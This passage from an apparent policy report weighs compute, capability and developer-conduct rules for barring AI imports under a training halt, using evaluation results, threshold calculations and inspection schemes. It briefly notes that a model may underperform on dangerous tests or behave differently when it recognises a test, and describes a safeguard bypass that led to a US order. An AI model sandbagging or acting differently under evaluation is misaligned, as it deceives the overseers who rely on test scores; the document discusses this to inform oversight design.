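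The threshold also determines which well-known models are banned. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A threshold of 10^24 would bar all three unless older models were exempt, while a threshold of 10^25 would allow them. The higher threshold would also put member-state firms at a disadvantage if they could not train new models above 10^24, because outside firms could sell their customers models trained with up to ten times as much compute as any new domestic one.

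### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

How capable a model is for a given amount of training compute depends on the methods of the time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), at an improvement of 3× a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

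Estimates of the rate vary enormously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found 2–6× a year. *The Closing Window* collects estimates from 3× to 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how researchers arrive at such a number. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score and treats the score as depending on compute and on the quality of the methods:

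capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k, about 0.168, is the gain in capability from each one-unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore keep capability constant while ln(compute) falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means dividing compute by e^1.77, or roughly 6. This is the central estimate, but results for three separate families of models ranged from 1× to 50×. For the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate was 9×.

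Any such rate can be used to calculate how long a capability takes to fall below a compute threshold. The time in months is 12 × ln(reduction needed) ÷ ln(yearly rate). The table applies this formula, with the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP as the threshold, to a model at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and to the frontier chatbot in case A, at 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | From 10^25 to 10^24 | From 5×10^26 to 10^24 |
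|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 68 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 42 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 27 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 18 months |

At the fastest rate, an outside developer could match today's frontier chatbot in a year and a half with a model that the rule allows. At the slowest rate, it would take more than five years.

Rates of algorithmic progress may vary with model size and over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effect of many known improvements in small experiments and found a total gain of about 7.9×, against a published estimate of 22,000× for a decade of progress. At larger scales, 72% of the measured gain (in logarithmic terms) came from the switch from older networks to transformers. The experiments were too small to show much about models near 10^24 FLOP, but the concentration of gains in one change matters for predicting when a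 compute threshold will fail. Scher and colleagues similarly say that the transformer alone saved about two years' worth of compute.

MIRI's remedy for this drift is to ban research that makes training more efficient, but the ban binds only members. An outside laboratory may keep improving its methods, and a chip shortage would give it a strong reason to. The capability achievable under the import threshold would therefore keep rising after capability under the domestic threshold had levelled off, so a threshold that remained safe for members' own developers could become too lenient for imports.

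### Distillation and run-time compute

Distillation can make a model more capable than its training compute would suggest, without any new discovery. A developer can train a huge model at home, use it to teach a small one, and export only the small one.

A student model trained on a much larger teacher's output can have a low compute total. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4×10^22 FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters then writes a billion tokens of worked solutions, generating them takes 2×10^21 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token. Training the student on those solutions adds only about 4×10^19. Under the Commission's cumulative method, the total is still less than 9×10^22, under a tenth of the MIRI limit. If the teacher's own training took 5×10^26 FLOP, the student's total is less than one five-thousandth of that.

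A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can be far more capable than its compute suggests. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared students trained on a stronger model's written reasoning with students given ordinary instruction training, at matched compute. Among students of about 7 billion parameters or more, those trained on reasoning did as well or better on open-ended tasks. Smaller students trained on reasoning tended to produce long wrong answers. The tests were ordinary benchmark tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter student does not equal a frontier teacher.

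A drafter could close the gap by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. The New York legislature tried something close to this in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The student above would take about 48,000 hours to train on one H100, so it would not be covered unless the chip cost more than $100 an hour. Without a minimum cost, officials would have to establish which model taught which, often from text that anybody could have copied off the internet. The compute rule would then lose its main attraction, which is that officials can simply read off a number.

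Developers can also make a model more capable after training. Reasoning models give better answers when they run longer on a problem, and the training total excludes that computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime bases its duties only on training compute. *The Closing Window* suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with a large amount of run-time compute, it may need big clusters that inspectors already monitor. That holds for open weights running in a member state. But an outside developer's hosted service runs on computers in a non-member state, where the coalition has no inspectors and the developer can increase the compute per question at any time. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on operating compute as well as training compute, but a coalition cannot enforce an operating cap on machines it does not control.

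### The argument over compute as a proxy

Researchers were arguing over these weaknesses before anyone proposed a halt of this kind. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments were writing them would probably fail. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available first filter because regulators can measure it early and cheaply, but that compute alone should not determine what a developer must do.

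Later work has moved towards the narrower claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats every threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing laws rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to verify them. It lists distillation, fine-tuning and spreading training across reporting boundaries as ways to avoid the threshold. *Beyond Training* accepts compute as a pre-screen for capable models but rejects it as a way to govern them afterwards.

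Most defenders of compute thresholds recommend them only as a first filter, so a ban based on compute alone would go further than they advise. Supporters of a halt can reply that they weigh the possible errors differently. Scher and colleagues set their limit deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and too high a limit could be catastrophic. They accept that this will exclude some harmless large models. Their reasoning does not address small models that distillation has made dangerous.

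### Lowering the line on a schedule

If models trained with less compute become as capable as those the ban covers, the coalition can lower the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission can do this without a full vote of Parliament, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this power as a model. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

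A schedule for lowering the threshold has to assume how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and researchers disagree about that rate. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, a coalition that assumed a 3× reduction a year would set the threshold at 3.3×10^23 after twelve months. One that assumed 60× would set it at 1.7×10^22, twenty times lower. Assuming too slow a rate would admit dangerous models, while assuming too fast a rate would bar many harmless ones. A major discovery could also bring two years of expected progress in a single month, leaving the scheduled threshold too high.

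Each cut to the threshold bars more ordinary products. A threshold that starts at 10^24 reaches 10^22, the training compute of the translation model in case B, in about 50 months if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, 31 months at a factor of 6 and 13 months at a factor of 60. By then the rule has lost most of its great advantage over a country rule. Koopmanschap and Barten find that domestic rules face the same pressure, because as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more actors can commit one and enforcement costs more.

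Lowering the threshold also creates two problems for members. A product that was legal to import last year may exceed the new threshold without having changed, so firms that built it into their systems would have to replace it unless the coalition exempted older versions. The coalition must also choose where the lower threshold applies. If it applies only to imports, the coalition can no longer claim that outsiders face the same limit as members. If it applies domestically too, developers in member states, who have stopped improving their methods, lose some of the training they were allowed to do because outsiders have kept improving theirs.

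### The five test cases

The results below assume a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the Commission's cumulative count, and no allowance for the teacher's training in a distilled model.

The frontier chatbot in case A exceeds the threshold whether it is set at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26. But it could still be admitted if the coalition exempts all outside models trained before the agreement, to treat them the same as members' own models. Exempting only members' older models would keep the chatbot out, but it would treat outsiders differently. This difference would be small in a coalition of middle powers, whose firms have few models of that size to protect. If the coalition included the United States and China, members would be selling many large older models while refusing foreign ones of the same age. In either coalition, the developer could still sell a distilled version of the chatbot.

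A compute threshold admits the translation model in case B, as a safety rule should. But the only pressure the ban puts on the model's developer is the loss of its largest products, so it gives little leverage over a company that earns most of its money from small models.

Case C, the photo-editing app, should pass easily, but its vendor may have no training-compute figure to report, so the rule needs a default for missing figures. Assuming the compute was above the threshold would ban a harmless app, while assuming it was below would reward developers who keep no records. Under the six-operations formula, a model with 100 million parameters would need more than a quadrillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A coalition could therefore safely admit most tiny models without asking about their training.

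The MIRI threshold bars the open-weight model in case D, at 4×10^24, but the EU threshold admits it. The member-state firm can't get under the MIRI threshold by adapting the model, because the cumulative count includes the original model's compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's compute. For this model that would be about 1.3×10^24, more than the MIRI draft allows for any new training run, so the firm's version would almost always remain the outsider's model. The firm could restart the count by distilling the model into a new one of its own. Without a date exemption, the firm could fairly complain that domestic rivals still run their own older models.

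Under inspection, the developer in case E can sell any new model it makes, because its halt keeps those models below the threshold. Its older frontier models raise the same question about dates as the chatbot in case A. But the developer gains no advantage under the rule from having stopped, because a rival that still trains at 5×10^26 FLOP and exports only small distilled models gets the same market access.

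## Barring models above a capability threshold

A small model distilled from a frontier system can fall below a compute threshold and still be dangerous. Under a capability rule, the coalition would bar any outside model that performed above a set level in tests, regardless of who made it or how little computation its training took.

### The case for testing the model itself

The coalition fears particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a pathogen, or doing AI research with little human help. A developer's nationality and training budget are only indirect evidence of these. Under a capability threshold, the 7-billion-parameter student described above would face the same tests as its teacher, and so would a model trained with an efficient new method. The coalition would not have to lower its threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms. A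 large model that turned out to be harmless could be allowed in.

Officials with access to a model could also measure its performance themselves, without relying on the developer's records as a compute rule does.

A capability threshold also treats models with the same scores alike, wherever they come from. As with a compute threshold, this answers the complaint about discrimination only if members' own models face the same test.

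### What a threshold could measure

A threshold on dangerous tasks covers only a few abilities. Good tests already exist for cyber attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a public test called ExploitBench. The test gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 points on each for progress towards a working attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, earned 21% of the available points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%. A coalition that set its threshold at 30% would admit the Chinese model and bar the two American ones.

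Biological danger is harder to score. CAISI's biology test records how readily a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so it measures safeguards more than ability. To measure ability, a coalition would need experts to grade the answers, or laboratory trials.

For a halt regime, skill at AI research may matter most, because a model that is good at it could help a laboratory resume the race. In one existing test, PostTrainBench, an AI agent tries to improve four language models by further training, and the models are then scored on seven benchmarks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, China's GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.1% and its newer Fable 5 scored 30.7%. A threshold of 32% would bar GLM-5.2 but admit Fable 5, which the American government had restricted that June over its cyber abilities.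 The coalition would therefore need a separate threshold for each danger, and would bar a model that crossed any of them.

A threshold on general ability needs a single score that combines many skills. One candidate is the Intelligence Index, published by the private company Artificial Analysis. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on it in August 2026. A treaty could bar models that score above 50, but it would have to specify an edition of the index because the company may change the tests.

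CAISI has a scale of its own, which a government body controls. It borrows a method from school examinations, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 results, DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. If a coalition set its line at 1,000 points, chance would determine whether Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was barred, because it scored 999 with a margin of error of 27 points either way.

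Task length is easier for lawmakers to understand. METR, an American research nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A coalition could bar any model that reaches eight hours, a full working day. To set a much higher threshold, testers would need people to work through tasks lasting weeks.

A relative threshold compares a model with its rivals. It could bar the ten highest-ranked models, or any model less than 12 months behind the best. A Chinese draft uses leaderboard rank as a criterion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and acknowledges that this benchmark moves.

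A threshold set relative to the best current model suits a regulator that wants to inspect the newest models, but it works poorly for a halt. If the coalition bars every model less than 12 months behind the world's best and outside laboratories keep advancing, today's frontier chatbot becomes legal within about a year without having become any safer. Measuring from the members' own best model avoids this, but that model stops improving once the halt begins, so the threshold becomes fixed.

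### How American officials tested two Chinese models

CAISI's recent evaluations show what a government can learn about a foreign model without the developer's help. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) ran nine tests in five areas, from cyber attacks to mathematics. It committed to the list in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which the Chinese model did badly. Two tests were not public, which reduces the chance that the questions were in the model's training data.

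CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models about two months old. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A rule barring models less than six months behind the frontier would have admitted V4 Pro on CAISI's evidence but excluded it on DeepSeek's.

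Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. A month later, CAISI published its assessment, judging GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old, and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on the private software test.

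| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser flaws) | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

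All figures are percentages from CAISI's July report. A general index based on the last two rows would barely separate the models, although their scores on attacks differ by a factor of almost three.

Both Chinese models have open weights, which made them much easier to test. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers, with its own settings and budgets. It then reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. Z.ai could not see the questions, add a filter or swap in another version. Anyone else can repeat the exercise, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the private firm's own cyber tests of Z.ai's model. A tester with the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals or train it further to see what more it can do, although CAISI did neither.

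Testers can do much less with a hosted service. The provider can see their requests and can change the model or its filters at any time. CAISI did not use the Chinese companies' hosted versions and warns that those might give different results, especially on safeguards. For the American models, which are closed, it measured ability on versions the public cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. A coalition could demand the same access as a condition of sale, but it would still have to trust the developer to keep selling the version it had submitted.

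### The June 2026 order and the secret threshold

CAISI measures models but does not decide which ones are too capable to sell. The American government made that decision in a letter to Anthropic about foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The directive covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

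Anthropic believes the trigger was a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the demonstration did not distinguish Fable from products that stayed on sale, and a rule barring models with that ability would have covered those products too.

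The government then treated the two models differently. The National Law Review recounts that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The decision therefore depended on a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. An import rule would also have to decide whether safeguards count. It could reasonably count those on a hosted service, which the provider controls, but should not count those on open weights, which anyone who downloads the model can remove.

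Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to create a regular process for such decisions. It was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and tells agencies to build a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the executive order never defines "covered frontier model".

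Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Politico's sources, cited in Semafor's *View*, said that it would cover only American developers' top products. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether it would cover models still in development. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

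As Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also keeps developers from training their models on the test questions. But a coalition of many states could hardly keep a threshold secret, and companies outside it would need to know the threshold before building products for its market.

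De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that, as a compromise, officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review but keep the test questions secret. Export rules for encryption have long taken a similar approach, with a published cut-off based on key length and classified methods of assessment. A developer would then know what the coalition was looking for, but not its own exact score.

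The American episode is imperfect evidence about a treaty, because the order was hurried and concerned one kind of danger, and a coalition would have more time to write its definitions. But even with direct access to the companies and its own expert testers, the government had still not publicly stated the threshold months later.

### Aguirre's definition

Some of the difficulty comes from treating capability as one quantity. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* divides it into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental work). His concern is a system that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in all three. What he calls tool AI lacks at least one of them. For example, it may excel at a narrow job, or do many jobs but only under human supervision.

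Aguirre uses the combination to decide who should face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault, and would protect more limited systems from it. An import ban could use the same definition, with officials scoring a model on each property and barring it only if all three scores were high. A program that predicted the shapes of proteins better than any scientist would be allowed, because it does nothing else. Averaging the three scores would not work, because an extreme score on one property could offset a low score on another.

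Autonomy is hard to score because it depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. A developer can sell a general, highly intelligent model as an assistant that asks permission at every step, and a customer can then add software that lets it act by itself. At least for models with open weights, officials would have to score the most autonomous system that a customer could reasonably build.

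The definition would also allow a narrow model that excelled at writing cyber attacks or designing pathogens. This fits Aguirre's main aim of preventing a successor to human beings, and he proposes graded regulation for lesser risks. But a coalition that also wanted protection from misuse would have to keep the separate thresholds for dangerous tasks.

### The limits of testing

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses how rules built on proxies such as "frontier AI" or a compute threshold can miss what their drafters intended. A score on a capability test is also a proxy, though a closer one.

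Capability tests quickly become too easy. All five models in the table score at least 97% on the school competition problems, so those problems no longer distinguish a frontier model from one several months behind. Defenders of a ban can reply that regulators only need to know which side of the threshold a model is on. Even an easy test helps with that, because a model that fails it can safely skip the harder ones. The problem becomes serious when the hardest available test is easier than the dangerous task. CAISI's scale helps because it keeps older tests and models in the calculation as testers add new ones. But a single score still combines skills that do not improve together, so CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber.

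Scores also depend on the software and instructions around a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and it attributes the difference between its coding scores and other testers' partly to the tools and budget it allows. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well systems find one common type of software flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while Semgrep's purpose-built workflow scored 53–61%. Some of that gap comes from the workflow, so a tester who ran only the bare model would underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

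The coalition can compare models by testing them all with the same tools and budget, as CAISI did, but this does not show the most that each model can do. To find that out, testers would have to put real effort into building tools for each model, and they could never be sure they had found the best ones.

A model may also do worse in a test than in use. It may refuse a task it can do, which lowers its score. CAISI switched off outer safeguards for this reason but left the models' trained refusals in place. A developer might also train a model to do badly on dangerous questions, or a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. If the weights are open, the tester can partly correct for these problems, because a little further training on similar tasks can bring out hidden abilities. With a hosted service, the tester depends on the developer for that training too.

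Developers now have reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities, as the gap between DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's suggests, but a capability ban would reward them for understating what their models can do.

Finally, a model can become more dangerous after the coalition has approved it, as users write better tools, adapt the weights or find ways round the safeguards. Anthropic says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, yet within days a new technique had led to the order, although the model had not changed.

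The usual remedy is a safety margin, which sets the threshold below the level considered dangerous. Suppose the coalition considers 30% on ExploitBench dangerous and expects better tools to raise a model's score by half after release. It should then refuse any model above 20%, which would narrowly exclude GLM-5.2, at 21.4%. The margin also excludes more models that are harmless, and its size is a guess. For hosted services, the coalition could also retest models every few months and withdraw approval, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

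### The five test cases

The results below assume separate thresholds for cyber, biological and AI-research capability, each somewhat below the level of the frontier models of the day. Testers measure hosted models with their outer safeguards switched off.

The rule bars the frontier chatbot in case A, and also a smaller model distilled from it if that model scores above the threshold. If safeguards counted in the assessment, the developer might offer a filtered version and argue, as Anthropic did for Fable, that it posed no more risk than products already on sale. A capability rule has the same problem as a compute rule, because applying the threshold equally would also take members' own equally capable models off their market. If a coalition that included the United States instead set the threshold at the capability of its own best model, the chatbot might be legal at first, and the ban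 would affect foreign models only once they surpassed the coalition's best.

A capability threshold allows the translation model in case B because the model cannot attempt the dangerous tasks. Its developer keeps the revenue, as it does under a compute rule.

The photo app in case C also passes, but somebody has to decide that it does. Testing every imported program for its ability to design pathogens would be absurd, so the coalition would need an easy way to exempt small and narrow models. An official could reasonably clear the photo app by running it.

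The open-weight model in case D is over the MIRI compute limit, but its size does not determine its capability score. If it is about as able as DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, it is weaker than V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind the frontier. It would probably pass. The member-state firm's adapted version would need its own test, because further training might have raised its cyber or research ability. That test would be easy to arrange because the weights and the firm are both inside the coalition. However, nobody would run it if the coalition copied the American framework's exclusion of open models.

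The developer in case E again gets no credit for having stopped. Its old frontier models are as dangerous to run as its rival's, so barring them is justified on safety grounds.

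## Barring only developers that have not accepted a verified halt

None of the rules considered so far rewards the developer in case E for stopping. Under a conduct rule, member states would admit AI from any outside developer that had accepted a verified halt obligation and refuse all AI from the rest.

### The case for judging the developer

Under a product-based rule, a laboratory that has not halted training can keep its customers in member states by sending them small distilled models. A conduct rule prevents this by banning everything the laboratory sells there, including its translation model and coding tool, until the training stops. Officials do not have to work out which of its models were distilled from which.

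A conduct rule also lets a company avoid the ban by accepting a verified halt, without waiting for its government, which may take years to join a treaty or never join. A board of directors already worried about the race would gain a commercial reason to stop. The coalition would gain inspectors in a country where it would otherwise have to rely on its intelligence services.

Developers would have less reason to hide dangerous capabilities than under a capability rule. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if dangerous capabilities trigger regulation, developers have an incentive not to investigate or disclose them. A halted developer could report that one of its old models was better at hacking than anyone had thought without losing its certificate.

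### From signature to certificate

The MIRI draft imposes its duties on states, which then pass laws for their own companies. To certify a company in a non-member state, the coalition would have to turn those duties into terms a company can accept. Suppose a laboratory outside the coalition owns 20,000 H100 chips in two data centres and wants to sell to member states. The steps below adapt the scheme Scher and colleagues wrote for states.

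1. The laboratory signs the obligation for itself and every business it controls, since it might otherwise split in two and certify only the harmless half. It accepts the same limits on training and research that bind member-state firms.
2. It declares its chips and training runs. Under the draft, states have 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available. They update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count until officials certify their destruction. For each planned run above 10^22 FLOP, the laboratory also opens its code and data to the inspectors and estimates the total compute.
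3. It admits inspectors, who compare the register with what is in the buildings and approve each of those runs in writing before it starts.
4. The coalition issues a certificate covering everything the laboratory sells, and publishes the list of certified companies for importers, cloud providers and customers to check.
5. The certificate lapses if the laboratory refuses access, conceals chips or breaks a limit. Members then cut off its hosted services and stop new sales.

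The last step needs safeguards so that an error in a register does not disconnect a hospital's software overnight. When one member accuses another of a breach, the draft gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. A certified company could be given the same time to respond.

Occasional visits would not be enough, because 20,000 H100s at 50% utilisation perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. The laboratory could therefore break the limit more than 70 times between two quarterly updates of its register.

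The draft also restricts research on faster AI chips, so a company such as Huawei, which designs both chips and models, might have to give up part of its chip business to qualify.

### What inspectors would need to see

Scher and colleagues allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites because a cluster of that size, running efficiently, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They count chips as one cluster if the chips share a site, work together on a task or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. A company therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several rooms.

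At the monitored sites, inspectors have to tell permitted work, such as running an old chatbot, from forbidden training. They could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the workloads in the operator's log to check that the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. If they still could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

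Research is harder to monitor, because much of it needs only a few people and a small number of chips. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where former frontier researchers now work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work, so interviewing one company's researchers is feasible. But some of them will leave. Any new employer in a member state is under the same ban, but the certificate does not stop researchers from moving to a non-member state and joining a rival that has not halted.

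Inspectors also have to consider sites the company has not declared. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inside a member state, the authorities can also demand reports from chip owners, read sales records and send the police. In a non-member state, the coalition would depend on satellites, chip-export records and employees willing to talk, unless the local government helped. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, and the coalition could extend that to the staff of certified companies. Even so, it would know less about an outside developer than about a similar company in a member state.

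Evaluators who enter the laboratories for other reasons might do some of the checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. People who work inside a laboratory every day might notice things that cameras miss, such as a new training method or an undeclared project. In that respect they would resemble the auditors in the MIRI draft.

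Outside model evaluators would still supply only a small part of what the coalition needs to certify a halt. The companies have promised to let outsiders look, not to stop, and they can withdraw that promise because it is voluntary. Evaluators would not normally count chips at every site or search for hidden ones. They would also need a duty to report breaches to the coalition, which the American government might forbid. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors with legal authority at every commercial nuclear plant.

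A domestic regulator could provide some legal backing. According to Lawfare, the American executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind its members. The design proposed in Lawfare would cover all frontier developers. However, the body would enforce American rules, which presumably would not include a halt if the United States had refused to join one.

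### The home government

A treaty body or a foreign government cannot send inspectors into a non-member state without that state's consent. A company can invite private auditors, but its government can forbid it to show them code, chips or staff records, and probably would if it saw the company as a national asset. Taiwan's nuclear inspections, which Scher and colleagues suggest as a model, are weak evidence that inspections could work without a government's consent, because the Taiwanese authorities agreed to them.

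A closer precedent comes from accounting. For years China refused to let the American audit regulator inspect Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 threatened to end American trading in those companies' shares, and in 2022 Beijing signed an agreement allowing the inspections. The threat was aimed at individual companies, but it led their government to change its policy. Audit papers are much less sensitive than a frontier laboratory's code, though, and few coalitions could threaten a loss as large as exclusion from American stock markets.

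The safety argument for a country rule also applies here, because even a government that had admitted inspectors could later order the company to resume training, or take over its chips and staff. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government could gather chips into monitored sites through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation. A government outside the halt could use a similar power to gather chips for a national project. It could also hire the researchers, as the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

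Since the June order against Anthropic, American interference has restricted AI companies and has not forced any of them to train. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria.

If a government seized a certified laboratory, the coalition could withdraw the certificate at once, but that would punish a company that no longer controlled its own chips. The inspectors' expulsion would at least warn the coalition, though the warning's usefulness would depend on how quickly the government could train a dangerous model on the seized chips.

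The coalition could reduce this risk by requiring certified companies to keep their large clusters in member states. The home government could not then shut inspectors out of the data centres or seize the chips. It could still recruit the staff and take any copies of the weights kept at home, and the coalition would still have to look for hidden clusters. The MIRI draft already lets outsiders rent chips in member states, because inspectors monitor the sites. Companies would have their own reason to accept this, because the members' chip controls would eventually leave them short of hardware if they kept everything at home.

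### Certifying countries or companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, avoid conflict with the home government by testing the government itself. They propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, and explicitly not firms or AI projects, by checking whether each had written international safety standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified jurisdictions. These states might have to adopt that import rule to keep their own certificates, so enforcement would continue unless a government acted to end it.

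The model comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign country supervises its airlines to international standards, without assessing each airline. If the country fails, the agency can keep its airlines out of the United States, including any that are well run.

Certifying countries has two advantages for a halt. A national regulator can fine a company or withdraw its licence, whereas an international body can only report on it. A national regulator can also inspect a laboratory without revealing its algorithms to foreigners. Trager and colleagues take the fear of revealing secrets seriously, noting a belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. That fear would be acute under the MIRI draft, in which American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs and interview researchers.

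They allow some monitoring of individual companies. The organisation they propose could inspect firms directly if the home state asked, mainly to help countries that could not afford a regulator, and the home state would still impose the penalties. They also consider making such monitoring a condition of trade. They expect this to be controversial, because it extends one country's law into another's territory, and think it might make jurisdictional certification less attractive.

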